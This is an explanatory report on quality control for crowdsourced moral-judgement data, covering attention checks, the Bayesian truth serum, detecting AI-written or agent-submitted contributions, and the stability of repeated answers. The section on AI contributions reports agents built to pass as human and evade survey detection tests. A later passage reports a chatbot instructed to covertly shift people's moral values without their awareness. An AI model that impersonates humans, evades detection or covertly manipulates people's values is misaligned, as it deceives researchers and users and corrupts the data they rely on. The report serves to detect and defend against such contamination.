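An attention question has an answer that is obvious to anyone who reads it. In one example from Community Alignment, the prompt is a request for an essay for a high school science project, and the four responses are an essay, a recipe, a joke and something about booking a Mediterranean cruise. Such questions suit moral work well because the right answer doesn't depend on the contributor's moral outlook. Someone who clicks at random still passes a quarter of the time, so one question isn't enough.

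Attention questions made up 9.4% of the training tasks, and Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two. With ten training tasks each, though, an annotator would see only about one attention question on average, and anyone who saw only one could not be removed under this rule. Under a second rule, a group of 500 annotators could not start the main task until the group had passed at least 85% of its attention questions. If careful annotators always pass, a group in which one person in five clicks at random would just meet the 85% threshold.

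Duplicated items can help detect careless contributors even where no answer is correct. In *XPASS-VIS*, Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) asked 145 people to rate the beauty of artworks, outfits and landscapes, showing 12 items in each category twice. They flagged anyone whose average difference between the two ratings was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the group's mean. This catches random clicking without penalising unusual taste. But if many people click at random, they raise the group's mean and become harder to detect. Someone who reconsiders a hard case also looks inconsistent, so repeating questions over several days needs separate treatment.

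Identical answers are another warning sign. Hayashi and colleagues flagged people who gave the same rating far more often than others did, and NormBank had a similar check for workers whose annotations hardly varied. In moral work, however, the mix of items can make identical answers reasonable. Someone who marks forty descriptions of theft as wrong may have read them all carefully. Designers should include enough harmless acts in each batch that no sincere contributor would give the same answer throughout.

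Checking response times catches people who answer before they could have read the case. Hayashi and colleagues did the tasks themselves to set minimum times of 10 seconds for a picture and 30 seconds for a one-minute video. They removed annotators who were too fast on more than 20% of items, and also dropped 3,254 fast responses. The three checks together removed 16 of the 145 annotators, or 11%. For moral questions, the minimum should be based on reading time alone, since a person with a firm view may need no time to think. A slow answer is little evidence of careful reading, because the worker may have taken a break.

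Written justifications reveal more than the others because they show whether a person has a reason at all. Zhang and colleagues asked for one on 28% of annotations in the main phase and removed people who repeatedly wrote poor ones. They also removed annotators for copying and pasting or for suspected use of an AI tool to write the text. The explanations are also useful data, and 44% of the comparisons in the finished dataset have one. But reviewers may mistake fluency for thought. A sincere contributor who has a strong moral intuition but can't put it into words, or has to write in a second language, will score worse than a glib one.

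The Moral Integrity Corpus used a script to catch the crudest filler. Each rule needed at least three different words and could not use the same pair of words three times. Workers also wrote a better reply for the chatbot, which had to differ from the rule and pass a spelling and grammar check. A script like this stops workers from pasting the same phrase repeatedly, but it would not catch an implausible rule such as "It is wrong to eat soup."

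### Audits and removal

In an audit, a person reads a sample of finished work. NormBank's three audits covered 750 annotations in total, which is enough to estimate the collection's overall quality but could easily miss individual unreliable workers. A worker who supplied one in every 500 annotations would have about a 22% chance of not appearing in any of the samples. Sampling a few annotations from every contributor would ensure that some of each person's work is checked.

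An inspector for the Moral Integrity Corpus checked only the rules written in the main task, not the labels, because workers who wrote good rules generally labelled them well too. The project rejected poor work and blocked workers after repeated rejections. On Mechanical Turk, a worker whose work is rejected can lose the fee and have their acceptance rate lowered, which is harsh if the instructions were at fault. A project can pay for a doubtful contribution and still leave it out of the data.

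Zhang and colleagues say they mainly tried to improve annotators' work through extra guidance, but they also removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. That is about 10% of the annotators if the final count of 3,603 includes them, and 9% if it doesn't. The rate is close to the 11% in the study of beauty. Neither figure shows how many of the people removed were careless and how many were merely unusual.

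NormBank shows how much can remain uncertain after all these steps. Outside evaluators judged 82.5% of a sample of its situations sensible, meaning that the conditions could all hold at once, but only 55% correct, compared with 61% of entries generated by a version of GPT-3. Ziems and colleagues attribute disagreements over correctness to differences in age, profession and worldview, and consider their quality control a success. They are probably right that some evaluators didn't know the customs in question, and GPT-3 may have scored well by producing mostly conventional cases that everyone recognises. But quality control that catches careless work may still do little to ensure that entries are true.

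NormBank's workers earned a median of $30 an hour, partly through a bonus for each extra condition they added to a norm. The bonus encouraged detail, but it may also have encouraged padding. Evaluators found that about 27% of the conditions did not help to express any rule or expectation.

### Paying for honesty without an answer key

None of these checks gives an attentive person a reason to be honest. A contributor who holds an unpopular view can hide it and pass every one of them. The employer can't pay a bonus for correct answers because there is no answer key, so it can only compare people's answers with each other.

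Paying people for agreeing with the majority would teach them to guess the majority view. Peer prediction instead treats each contributor's answer as a forecast of a peer's answer. Suppose the employer knows from earlier data that someone who thinks an act is wrong has an 80% chance of being paired with a peer who also thinks it is wrong, while someone who thinks the act is fine has a 40% chance of being paired with such a peer. The employer uses these figures as the forecasts and pays according to the logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer the peer gave. A contributor who thinks the act is wrong expects a score of −0.50 for saying so and −0.84 for lying. (The employer can add a constant to make all payments positive.) However, the employer must know the 80% and the 40% beforehand, and for a new moral question those are the kind of facts it is trying to learn.

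In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a method that avoids this requirement, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each contributor answers two questions: what do you think, and what share of the other contributors will give each answer? The method then scores an answer by how much more common it is than people predicted:

information score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* predictions. Suppose 30% of contributors say that eating meat is wrong, and everyone predicted 15%. Each contributor who gave that answer scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15), or about 0.69. The other 70% said it is fine, but everyone predicted 85%, so they each score ln(0.70 ÷ 0.85), or about −0.19.

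Each person also receives a score for the accuracy of their predictions, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. In the example, everyone made the same mistake and loses 0.07. Contributors' total scores sum to zero, so some people can gain only if others lose.

The method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who objects to eating meat usually expects more people to share that objection than a meat-eater does. They therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate their view, which would give it a positive score. Honesty is provably each person's best strategy as long as everyone else is honest too. In the example, the minority scored higher than the majority, so the method treated dissenters better than a filter based on agreement would. But minority views don't always score well. A view held by 5% of people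 when everyone predicted 10% scores −0.69.

The truth serum gives everyone who chooses the same answer the same information score, whether or not they meant it. The score is an incentive to be honest, but it can't be used to identify which contributors lied.

### How well the truth serum works

The largest tests used questions where the researchers knew what honest answers would look like overall. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked nearly 4,000 people to flip a coin five times in private and report the results, and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. Without the truth serum, 43% were tails. When the researchers promised a 50-cent bonus to the third of participants with the highest information scores, 47% were tails, so the shortfall fell by more than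 half.

The scoring itself may not have produced this improvement. Participants in the coin experiment never saw their scores and knew only that an algorithm would measure how truthful they were. Frank and colleagues kept the formula secret in case someone exploited it. In a similar experiment with dice, one group saw the score for each option and another saw only the announcement. Both groups were more honest than people without the truth serum, and they did not differ from each other by a statistically significant amount. Much of the effect may come from the belief that an algorithm is detecting lies, and regular workers may lose that belief once they discuss it with each other.

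Tests on subjective questions are harder to interpret. Frank and colleagues also asked people what reward they wanted for completing a quiz on state capitals. The truth serum changed their answers, but nobody knows what the honest answers would have been. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) reviews studies in which people exaggerate what they would pay when no money changes hands. In one study the truth serum removed the exaggeration for only one of the goods tested, while in another it worked better than a solemn oath to tell the truth.

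*The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia*, a study of research misconduct, comes closer to morals. It asked PhD candidates about gift authorship, which means naming someone as an author who hasn't earned it. Although 31% admitted to it, the candidates guessed that 40% of their colleagues had done it and that only 42% of those would admit it. If that last guess is right, the true figure is about 73%. A more cautious calculation that combines the three estimates gives 46%. Asking about other people adds information about a shameful act, but estimates ranging from 31% to 73% don't settle how common it is.

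Some researchers already use the truth serum for moral questions. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) offered a $5 "honesty bonus" to the 10% of participants with the highest scores on subjective questions about fairness. The truth serum needs a fixed set of answers, so it didn't suit another question, which asked for a fair risk score as a number. For that question, the bonus went to the participants who wrote the most detailed and persuasive reasons. This rewards effort, but a persuasive reason may be insincere. The need for fixed answers also means that the truth serum could score labels in a moral knowledge base, but not rules that contributors write in their own words.

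*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) counts the need for many respondents as a major drawback, because the method compares predictions with the actual shares. A typical Scruples anecdote has eight voters, so one person's answer moves the actual share by 12.5 percentage points. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) explains that Prelec gave another formula for groups as small as three, which leaves out the two people being compared. The original formula also needs a minimum prediction, because if even one contributor predicts that nobody will give a particular answer, the geometric mean is zero and the score becomes infinite.

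*Eliciting health beliefs* adds that the method assumes people start from similar expectations about the group, and that the second question makes the task more tiring and harder to understand. The assumption is doubtful for moral questions, because people who live among others like themselves may have very different ideas of what the public thinks. Those ideas affect everyone's score.

A high score also doesn't indicate whether a moral view is correct. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity*, a short blog post, describes a related proposal to treat surprisingly common answers as more likely to be true, and suggests that it could apply even to the morality of abortion. This makes some sense for factual questions, because people who know an unusual fact often also know that others get it wrong. On a moral question, an answer may be surprisingly common just because people have been keeping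 quiet about it, whether it is a brave minority opinion or a prejudice.

Collusion is the most serious weakness for a public project. Suppose 10 of 100 contributors sincerely hold a view and everyone predicts 10%, so that all of them score zero. If 20 of the others secretly agree to claim that they hold it too, the share claiming the view rises to 30%. The plotters can predict this exactly because they know the plan, while the other 80 contributors still predict 10%. Each plotter then earns an honesty bonus of about 0.88, and each honest member of the majority scores about −0.35. The knowledge base would record three times the real support for the view.

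## Detecting contributions written by AI models

Attention questions, trial rounds and honesty bonuses are all designed for human respondents. But a contributor can paste a case into a chatbot and submit its reply, or hand the whole task to an agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser. The resulting answers look careful but may not reflect any person's moral opinion.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that the usual checks do little to detect an AI agent. Westwood built an agent, gave it a new fictional identity for each trial and set it 6,000 attention questions, and it got 10 wrong. Its answers also fitted its identities. As an 88-year-old grandmother, it reported having children but spending no time at their sports events, because they had grown up. On a question that required humans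 to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17.

The agent never endorsed two statements in a questionnaire about people's appetite for social chaos, whatever identity it adopted, probably because of the model's safety training. Some real people would agree with those statements, so moral data collected from a crowd of such agents would leave out unpopular views.

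### How many paid contributors use AI

In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise texts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. This figure may not apply to moral questions, because chatbots are unusually good at summarising.

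*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports an ordinary opinion survey about drones and privacy, run in the summer of 2025. Xu and Malkin suspected participants of using AI if they copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. On Prolific, a platform for academic research, they suspected 8% of participants in the basic survey. The figure on Mechanical Turk was 83.7%, even though they accepted only workers with at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, almost the same filter that NormBank used.

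Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents completing surveys rather than people pasting in AI-written answers. They tried 12 tests on several agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught many agents and almost no people. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven online platforms.

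Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a third study, which Prolific funded. The study's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine the detector.

| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
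|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Copying and pasting, or admitting AI use | 83.7% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failing any of five tests for agents | 41.0% | 6.0% to 19.6% |
| Prolific's study | A flag from its own detector | About 16% | Under 1% |

The gap between the first two rows is partly a matter of definition. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who get help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them a link, and agents that operate undetected on a platform for months. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound, and a builder needs different defences for each case.

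All three studies found Mechanical Turk much worse than the alternatives. Social Chemistry's annotators worked there in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so anyone repeating the exercise now should not expect the same kind of data. Mechanical Turk also stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Surveys that anyone can join through a public link can produce even worse data. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot care survey for which the researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

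### Moral-advice forums

A builder who collects verdicts from Reddit can only use the text to detect machine-written ones. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran a detector called Fast-DetectGPT over comments from 51 Reddit communities, including r/AITAH, where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The estimated machine-written share was low overall between 2022 and 2024, with a peak of about 8.5% in a forum for teenagers. To be cautious, they counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector was at least 99% confident. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubles the estimate.

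However, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) found in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* that Fast-DetectGPT could not reliably tell machine-written comments from human ones. Their sample included much shorter comments than La Cava and colleagues allowed, which probably explains some of the difference in results.

The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports a more recent scan by Pangram, which sells an AI detector. Between April and June 2026, Pangram classed 3% of short Reddit texts and 13% of texts over 250 words as fully AI-generated. If moral forums resemble the rest of Reddit, this affects the anecdotes more than the shorter verdicts. The common practice of filtering out short posts makes the problem worse. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) dropped r/AmItheAsshole posts of under 1,000 characters, which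 ensures enough detail but favours longer posts, where AI-generated text is more common.

An invented anecdote does limited harm because people can still judge a fictional quarrel sincerely. Invented verdicts are more harmful because they misreport people's opinions, and a verdict such as "not the asshole" plus a sentence of explanation is too short for a detector to assess. Volunteer moderators may be a better defence. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, partly credits them for Reddit's share of AI content being around 5%, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn. Gilbert moderates a Reddit forum and so isn't neutral, but waiting a few weeks before collecting posts takes no extra work and gives moderators time to remove fakes.

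### What machine answers do to the entries

Suppose 100 contributors judge whether an act is acceptable, and 20 of them submit one model's answer, which is always yes. If 40% of the other 80 answer yes, the total is 32 + 20 = 52 yes answers, so the entry records the act as acceptable even though most of those 80 think it isn't. A filter that then removes everyone who disagrees with the majority would remove 48 contributors, all of whom gave their own answers.

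AI answers to open questions also resemble each other. Xu and Malkin scored how similar in meaning the answers to one such question were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Suspected AI answers averaged 0.535 and the rest 0.347. The typical AI answer covered four themes and the typical human answer one, so a reviewer reading them one at a time might well prefer the AI's. But 30% of the humans wanted drone operators to delete their data, which only 11% of the AI answers mentioned.

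*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared AI text with answers people wrote before ChatGPT and found the AI text more uniform and more positive, particularly about social groups. A knowledge base built to a descriptive standard would understate how prejudiced people are if it included AI text. Under a prescriptive standard, the same text might look like an improvement, which makes it easy to overlook.

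Zhang, Walatka and colleagues made one of the few direct measurements on a moral question by asking respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Responses that failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, against 1.04 for those that passed. The Mechanical Turk average was 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. Removing the flagged responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which was not statistically significantly different from the in-person average. The difference can't be attributed to the model's morals alone, since someone who sends an agent to do a survey presumably approves of doing so. But the results do show that contamination can change the moral opinion a dataset records.

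Models may also have their own biases. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) reports that models favour women when assigning blame. It uses 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole on which at least 70% of voters agreed, along with versions of those posts that change the genders of the two parties. If 20 contributors to an entry consult a model with this bias, the entry counts the bias as the opinion of 20 people.

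If an AI model wrote some of the entries in a moral knowledge base, the next model trained on them would learn the earlier model's verdicts as if they were public opinion, and contributors might consult that new model in the next round. Evaluation also becomes less reliable, because a model gets credit for resembling people when it agrees with reference answers that are partly machine-written.

### Detection methods and their errors

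Typing records did best in the tests by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues. They were used to flag respondents who typed unusually fast or evenly, used too few keystrokes or pasted in suspicious ways. This measure alone flagged none of the 211 people and caught all but one of the agents that worked unaided. The designer of the agent it missed knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. That agent passed every test, but took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. The cost would deter someone who wants the fee, but not someone who wants to change what a model learns. Typing records caught only 63% of runs in which a person helped one commercial agent.

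A contributor who consults a chatbot in another window and then clicks "unacceptable" leaves no typing to examine. Xu and Malkin found that frequent window switching was a poor sign of AI use, with many false positives and false negatives. Asking for a short written reason lets the knowledge base's builder record typing and pasting. A single paste is weak evidence of AI use, since 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once.

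Blocking paste altogether backfired when Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk. About 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies, and 14% appeared to have disabled the recording software.

Where few people cheat, even a small false-positive rate can mean that many of those flagged are innocent. Suppose the five tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the rate found in person. About two in five of the 6% flagged on Prolific would then be innocent, compared with about one in 30 of those flagged on Mechanical Turk. A flag would therefore justify removal on Mechanical Turk but only a closer look on Prolific.

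Text detectors need long passages, but a rule of thumb like the one about the blender is a single sentence. Detectors can still help with written explanations if someone checks the results. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) screened participants' explanations with GPTZero, a commercial detector, and excluded 14 people whose flagged text was also long. It kept seven others whose flagged answers were short and didn't read like a chatbot's, though the detector alone would have excluded them too.

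Most researchers rely on their own judgement to detect AI-written contributions. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers had noticed AI-written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 44, 64% mentioned a recognisable style and only five had used a detector. Six of the 44 had kept the answers without treating them differently.

According to Rothschild and colleagues, survey platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a lasting identity for each respondent, verify devices and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. These checks make it harder to run many fake accounts, but a verified person can still paste in a chatbot's answer.

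Live sessions give the strongest assurance, according to Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. A researcher watches by video while the participant answers aloud. These sessions take a lot of staff time, and participants may hide unpopular moral views from an interviewer that they would reveal on an anonymous form.

Questions about personal life take less effort to use but provide weaker evidence. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, such as Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants. But 28% of the suspected AI users named a relative, a friend or someone else close to them, compared with 40% of the rest, so such an answer does little to show that a human wrote it.

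Asking people not to use AI is also worthwhile. Suspected use on Prolific fell from 8% to zero after such a request, although with 50 people in each group this could be chance. Anthropic's Claude agent refused the survey in all 30 attempts when the page asked for authentic human answers. Westwood's agent had instructions to pass as human, so a request would not have stopped it.

### Who gets excluded by mistake

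Several checks can wrongly flag people who write in a second language. Ibrahim and Zaki cite research showing that detectors are biased against non-native English writers. Someone who drafts an answer in a translation tool and pastes it in will also appear to be cheating. In a knowledge base that covers many cultures, these contributors may be the ones who know customs that others get wrong.

Weak English can also be a sign of fraud. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes a researcher who found that apparent bots were often people in other countries with little English, filling in surveys for money. They don't belong in a sample of Americans because they misstated where they live, so a project should check location directly rather than judge their prose.

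Unusual speed is also poor evidence that an AI model wrote a contribution. One group of researchers suggested that odd patterns in response times showed that bots were active on Prolific. The same group's *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* concedes that a critic convincingly showed these patterns to be insufficient evidence, but it maintains that agents are a danger.

In a survey of about 800 Prolific participants, summarised by Stanford's business school, the most common reason for using AI on open-ended questions was to get help expressing an opinion. About two-thirds said they had never used AI on such questions. A ban treats someone who polishes a sincere view the same as someone who has none. Builders can reduce the need for help by accepting rough notes, or answers in the contributor's own language to be translated later. Before discarding a flagged answer, they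 can also ask the contributor about it.

### Drafts that a model writes openly

Some projects openly use a model to write the entries. ValuePrism, the dataset behind *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), lists values, rights and duties that bear on particular situations. A language model generated them, and workers on Mechanical Turk checked a tenth of the collection. All three annotators approved 91% of those they checked. For 87%, all three also agreed with the model about whether the value, right or duty counts for or against the act.

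These rates are high, but approving a draft is easier than noticing what it lacks. Workers could add any value the model had missed, but did so only 0.35% of the time, perhaps because the lists were nearly complete or because the workers had little reason to think of more. The makers also asked 613 people from varied backgrounds, aiming to include marginalised groups, whether they agreed with each value and saw any missing perspective. This is a better test of whose morals the lists reflected, though it covered only 100 situations.

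If a project openly uses a model to write drafts and people to check them, users can at least see which words came from the model and which judgements came from people. This still depends on the checkers reading the drafts, and they could hand that job to a chatbot too. The project's builders can test the checking by removing an obvious consideration from some drafts and counting how many checkers put it back. For example, they could remove the child's safety from a case about leaving a toddler in a car.

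## Repeating questions to measure how stable a judgement is

A human contributor who answers attentively and sincerely may still give the opposite answer a week later. A project that asks each question only once can't detect this, because it records a firm conviction and a passing mood in the same way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people answer questions on which they have no opinion by forming a judgement on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Asking the same person again is the simplest way to find out how settled an answer is.

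Repeating a question tests whether a person's answers agree with each other, so the method needs no answer key and doesn't penalise unusual views. Someone who says five times that eating meat is wrong has a perfectly stable judgement, even if few others agree. But a stable answer isn't necessarily right or sincere. Someone with a firm prejudice will answer consistently, and so will a program that always submits the same verdict.

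Few projects ask annotators the same question twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. They also had 16 people label texts in four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and then label the same texts again two weeks later. About a quarter of the labels changed. The figure would probably be lower for ordinary texts, since the researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

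### Computing response stability

Response stability is the share of a person's answers to one repeated question that match the answer they give most often:

response stability = times the person gave their most frequent answer ÷ times they answered

Suppose someone judges on five occasions whether it's acceptable to read a partner's messages, and answers no, no, yes, no, no. Four of the five answers match the most frequent one, so the stability is 80%. With two possible answers, this measure can't fall below 50%.

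The measure overstates stability for people who have answered only a few times. Someone who answers by tossing a coin scores 100% when asked once, and on average 75% when asked three times, 69% when asked five times and 62% when asked ten times. If a project asks everyone three times and finds an average stability of 75%, it has no evidence that anyone holds an opinion.

The measure also does not reflect the order of the answers. The series "no, no, yes, yes, yes" and "yes, no, yes, no, yes" both score 60%, but the first looks like a change of mind and the second like indecision. For ratings on a scale, a project can report the average size of the change instead. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reported average shifts of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale for annotators who compared pairs of chatbot answers.

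### Kidney choices over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, and there were up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six pairs in every session, swapping the patients' positions and reordering their features to make the pairs harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions.

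In one hard pair from the second study, Patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and could work 10 hours a week after the operation. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but could work 30 hours a week and had waited two years longer. About 63% of answers favoured Patient A. Average stability was 85.8% on this pair, and 86.4% and 87.9% on the other two hard pairs. On three easy pairs, where more than 99% of answers agreed, stability was at least 99%.

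Boerstler and colleagues summarize their results by saying that people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10% to 18% of the time, though the averages for individual cases range only from about 10% to 14%. These percentages are shares of answers, and the share of people who changed an answer at least once was much higher. In the second study, only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

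Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people's answers varied. The researchers dropped any session in which a participant failed an attention check. In the second study, participants also had to confirm each choice in a separate window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer. For one pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice.

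Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and added up the weights for the two patients. On the hard pairs, people changed their answers more when the totals were close. Some of them may have been indifferent, since a person who finds two patients equally deserving can pick a different one each day without changing their mind.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They analysed only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. These participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. People who return for three sessions are probably more conscientious than average, so an ordinary crowd's answers may be less stable.

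### Changed answers and changed rules

A person can change an answer without changing the principle behind it. To separate the two, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in a session, which estimated how much each feature counted that day. They then had the models from two sessions judge 10,000 random pairs of patients, and corrected the agreement for chance:

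model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the score is 0.6. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both measures.

| | Steadier rule | Less steady rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

A builder could easily misjudge the 55 people whose answers changed while their rule stayed much the same. They weighed many features at once, so they may have faced more close decisions. Splitting a group at the median always puts about half of it in the less steady category, so the table doesn't show that half the participants were unreliable.

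A fitted rule can also appear to change when the person's real rule hasn't. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with simulated participants who always followed a fixed list of priorities. In the second study, models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on 88.6% of pairs, because a few dozen answers aren't enough to determine a rule exactly. For real people the figure was 79.6%. More than half of the disagreement between real people's sessions would therefore be expected even if their rules had stayed the same.

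### The ceiling on prediction

Unstable answers limit how well any model can predict them. Suppose a person gives their usual answer with probability *p*, which is at least one half, and the other answer the rest of the time, at random. A predictor that names the usual answer a share *q* of the time is right with probability

accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Expected accuracy is highest when *q*, the probability of predicting the person's usual answer, is 1. It then equals *p*, the probability that the person gives that answer. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, no predictor of their individual answers can average above 86%.

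The person's own earlier answer is an even worse guide. Two answers match when both are the usual one or both are the unusual one:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

A model that correctly predicts 80% of this person's answers is therefore more accurate than using their answers from last week as the prediction, but its accuracy is still below the ceiling.

Confusing the rate at which repeated answers match with the rate at which people give their usual answer can make one group look less stable than another. In Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, 22 people marked texts as hateful or not, and again two to eight weeks later. Their labels matched 74.5% of the time, which is the match rate to expect from people who give their usual answer 85% of the time. They were therefore about as stable as the kidney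 participants, whose figure for usual answers on hard pairs was 86%.

Treating the match rate between repeated answers as the highest possible accuracy can make a model look closer to perfect than it is. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave 1,052 Americans a long-running social survey twice, two weeks apart, and 79.5% of their answers matched. A language model given each person's interview and other survey answers predicted 72.8% of answers correctly, and a model with extra training on other participants' answers reached 75.2%. Park and colleagues use 79.5% as a benchmark, but a model's accuracy can exceed the match rate. If every question had two options, a perfect predictor could score as high as 88%.

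The ceiling assumes that answers vary at random. Someone who answers yes for one week and no for the next has a stability of 50%, but a predictor given the date they changed their mind could be right every time. The ceiling also applies to individuals rather than groups. The majority verdict of the 22 hate-speech annotators matched its earlier verdict 88.4% of the time, because some of the individual changes cancelled out.

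### Noise or moral learning

When a person's answer to a repeated question changes, a builder should store the most frequent answer if the change is noise, but the latest one if it reflects moral learning. Builders often can't tell which it is from the choices alone. For example, many of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them.

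Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked for signs that people changed their judgements because they had learned something. They asked people three times, about a week apart, to judge six dilemmas in which one person could die to save others. Between the first two rounds, 8% to 20% of participants switched sides, depending on the dilemma. A change based on reasons should usually last, but people who had switched were more likely than others to switch again in the third round. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People are not very good at reporting why they changed their minds, but both results suggest that most of the change over these few weeks was noise.

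A lasting change in someone's answers doesn't prove that they learned something either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants remained unaware of the chatbot's purpose. Someone who saw only their repeated answers couldn't tell this shift from a considered change of mind.

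When an answer changes and stays changed, the builder should ask the contributor why. If they changed it because they noticed a fact they had overlooked, that is a good reason to prefer the new answer. Which answer to use also depends on what the entry should report. If it should report the contributor's current view, the builder should use the latest settled answer, whatever caused the change. If it should report what the contributor would endorse on reflection, one answer given after careful thought can outweigh four hasty ones.

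### Letting people reconsider

Repetition can also improve answers. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. In the first round, people gave the two cases in a pair different ratings 62% of the time. When everyone judged the cases again, inconsistency fell by an average of 23% among people who saw the cases one at a time, 38% among those who saw both cases of a pair on one screen, and 48% in a third group, who also saw their earlier answers and a prompt to check them for consistency. The difference between the second and third groups was not statistically significant.

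Showing similar cases together therefore produces more considered answers with little extra effort, though 30% of the inconsistent pairs across the three groups stayed exactly as inconsistent as before. The joint showing also has to come after the stability measurement, because people who have just compared two cases no longer give independent answers.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. Someone who condemns insults against one group but tolerates them against another can become consistent by tolerating insults against both. The designers may also be mistaken about which cases are equivalent, and a contributor who keeps treating them differently may have noticed a difference the designers missed. It's better to ask contributors why their answers differ than to insist that the answers match.

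Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, found that people notice inconsistency more readily in others. A project could therefore have contributors check a fictional person's answers for inconsistencies before checking their own.

### Which items to repeat and how often

Repeating every question would multiply the cost, so a builder has to choose which ones to repeat. Most should be hard cases, because judgements on them are the least stable and reveal the most about how a person weighs competing concerns. A few easy cases should be repeated too, for comparison. In the longer version of their paper, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues describe a pilot in which 67 people judged 17 candidate pairs. The researchers then chose six pairs that differed in kind and in how much people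 had agreed on them.

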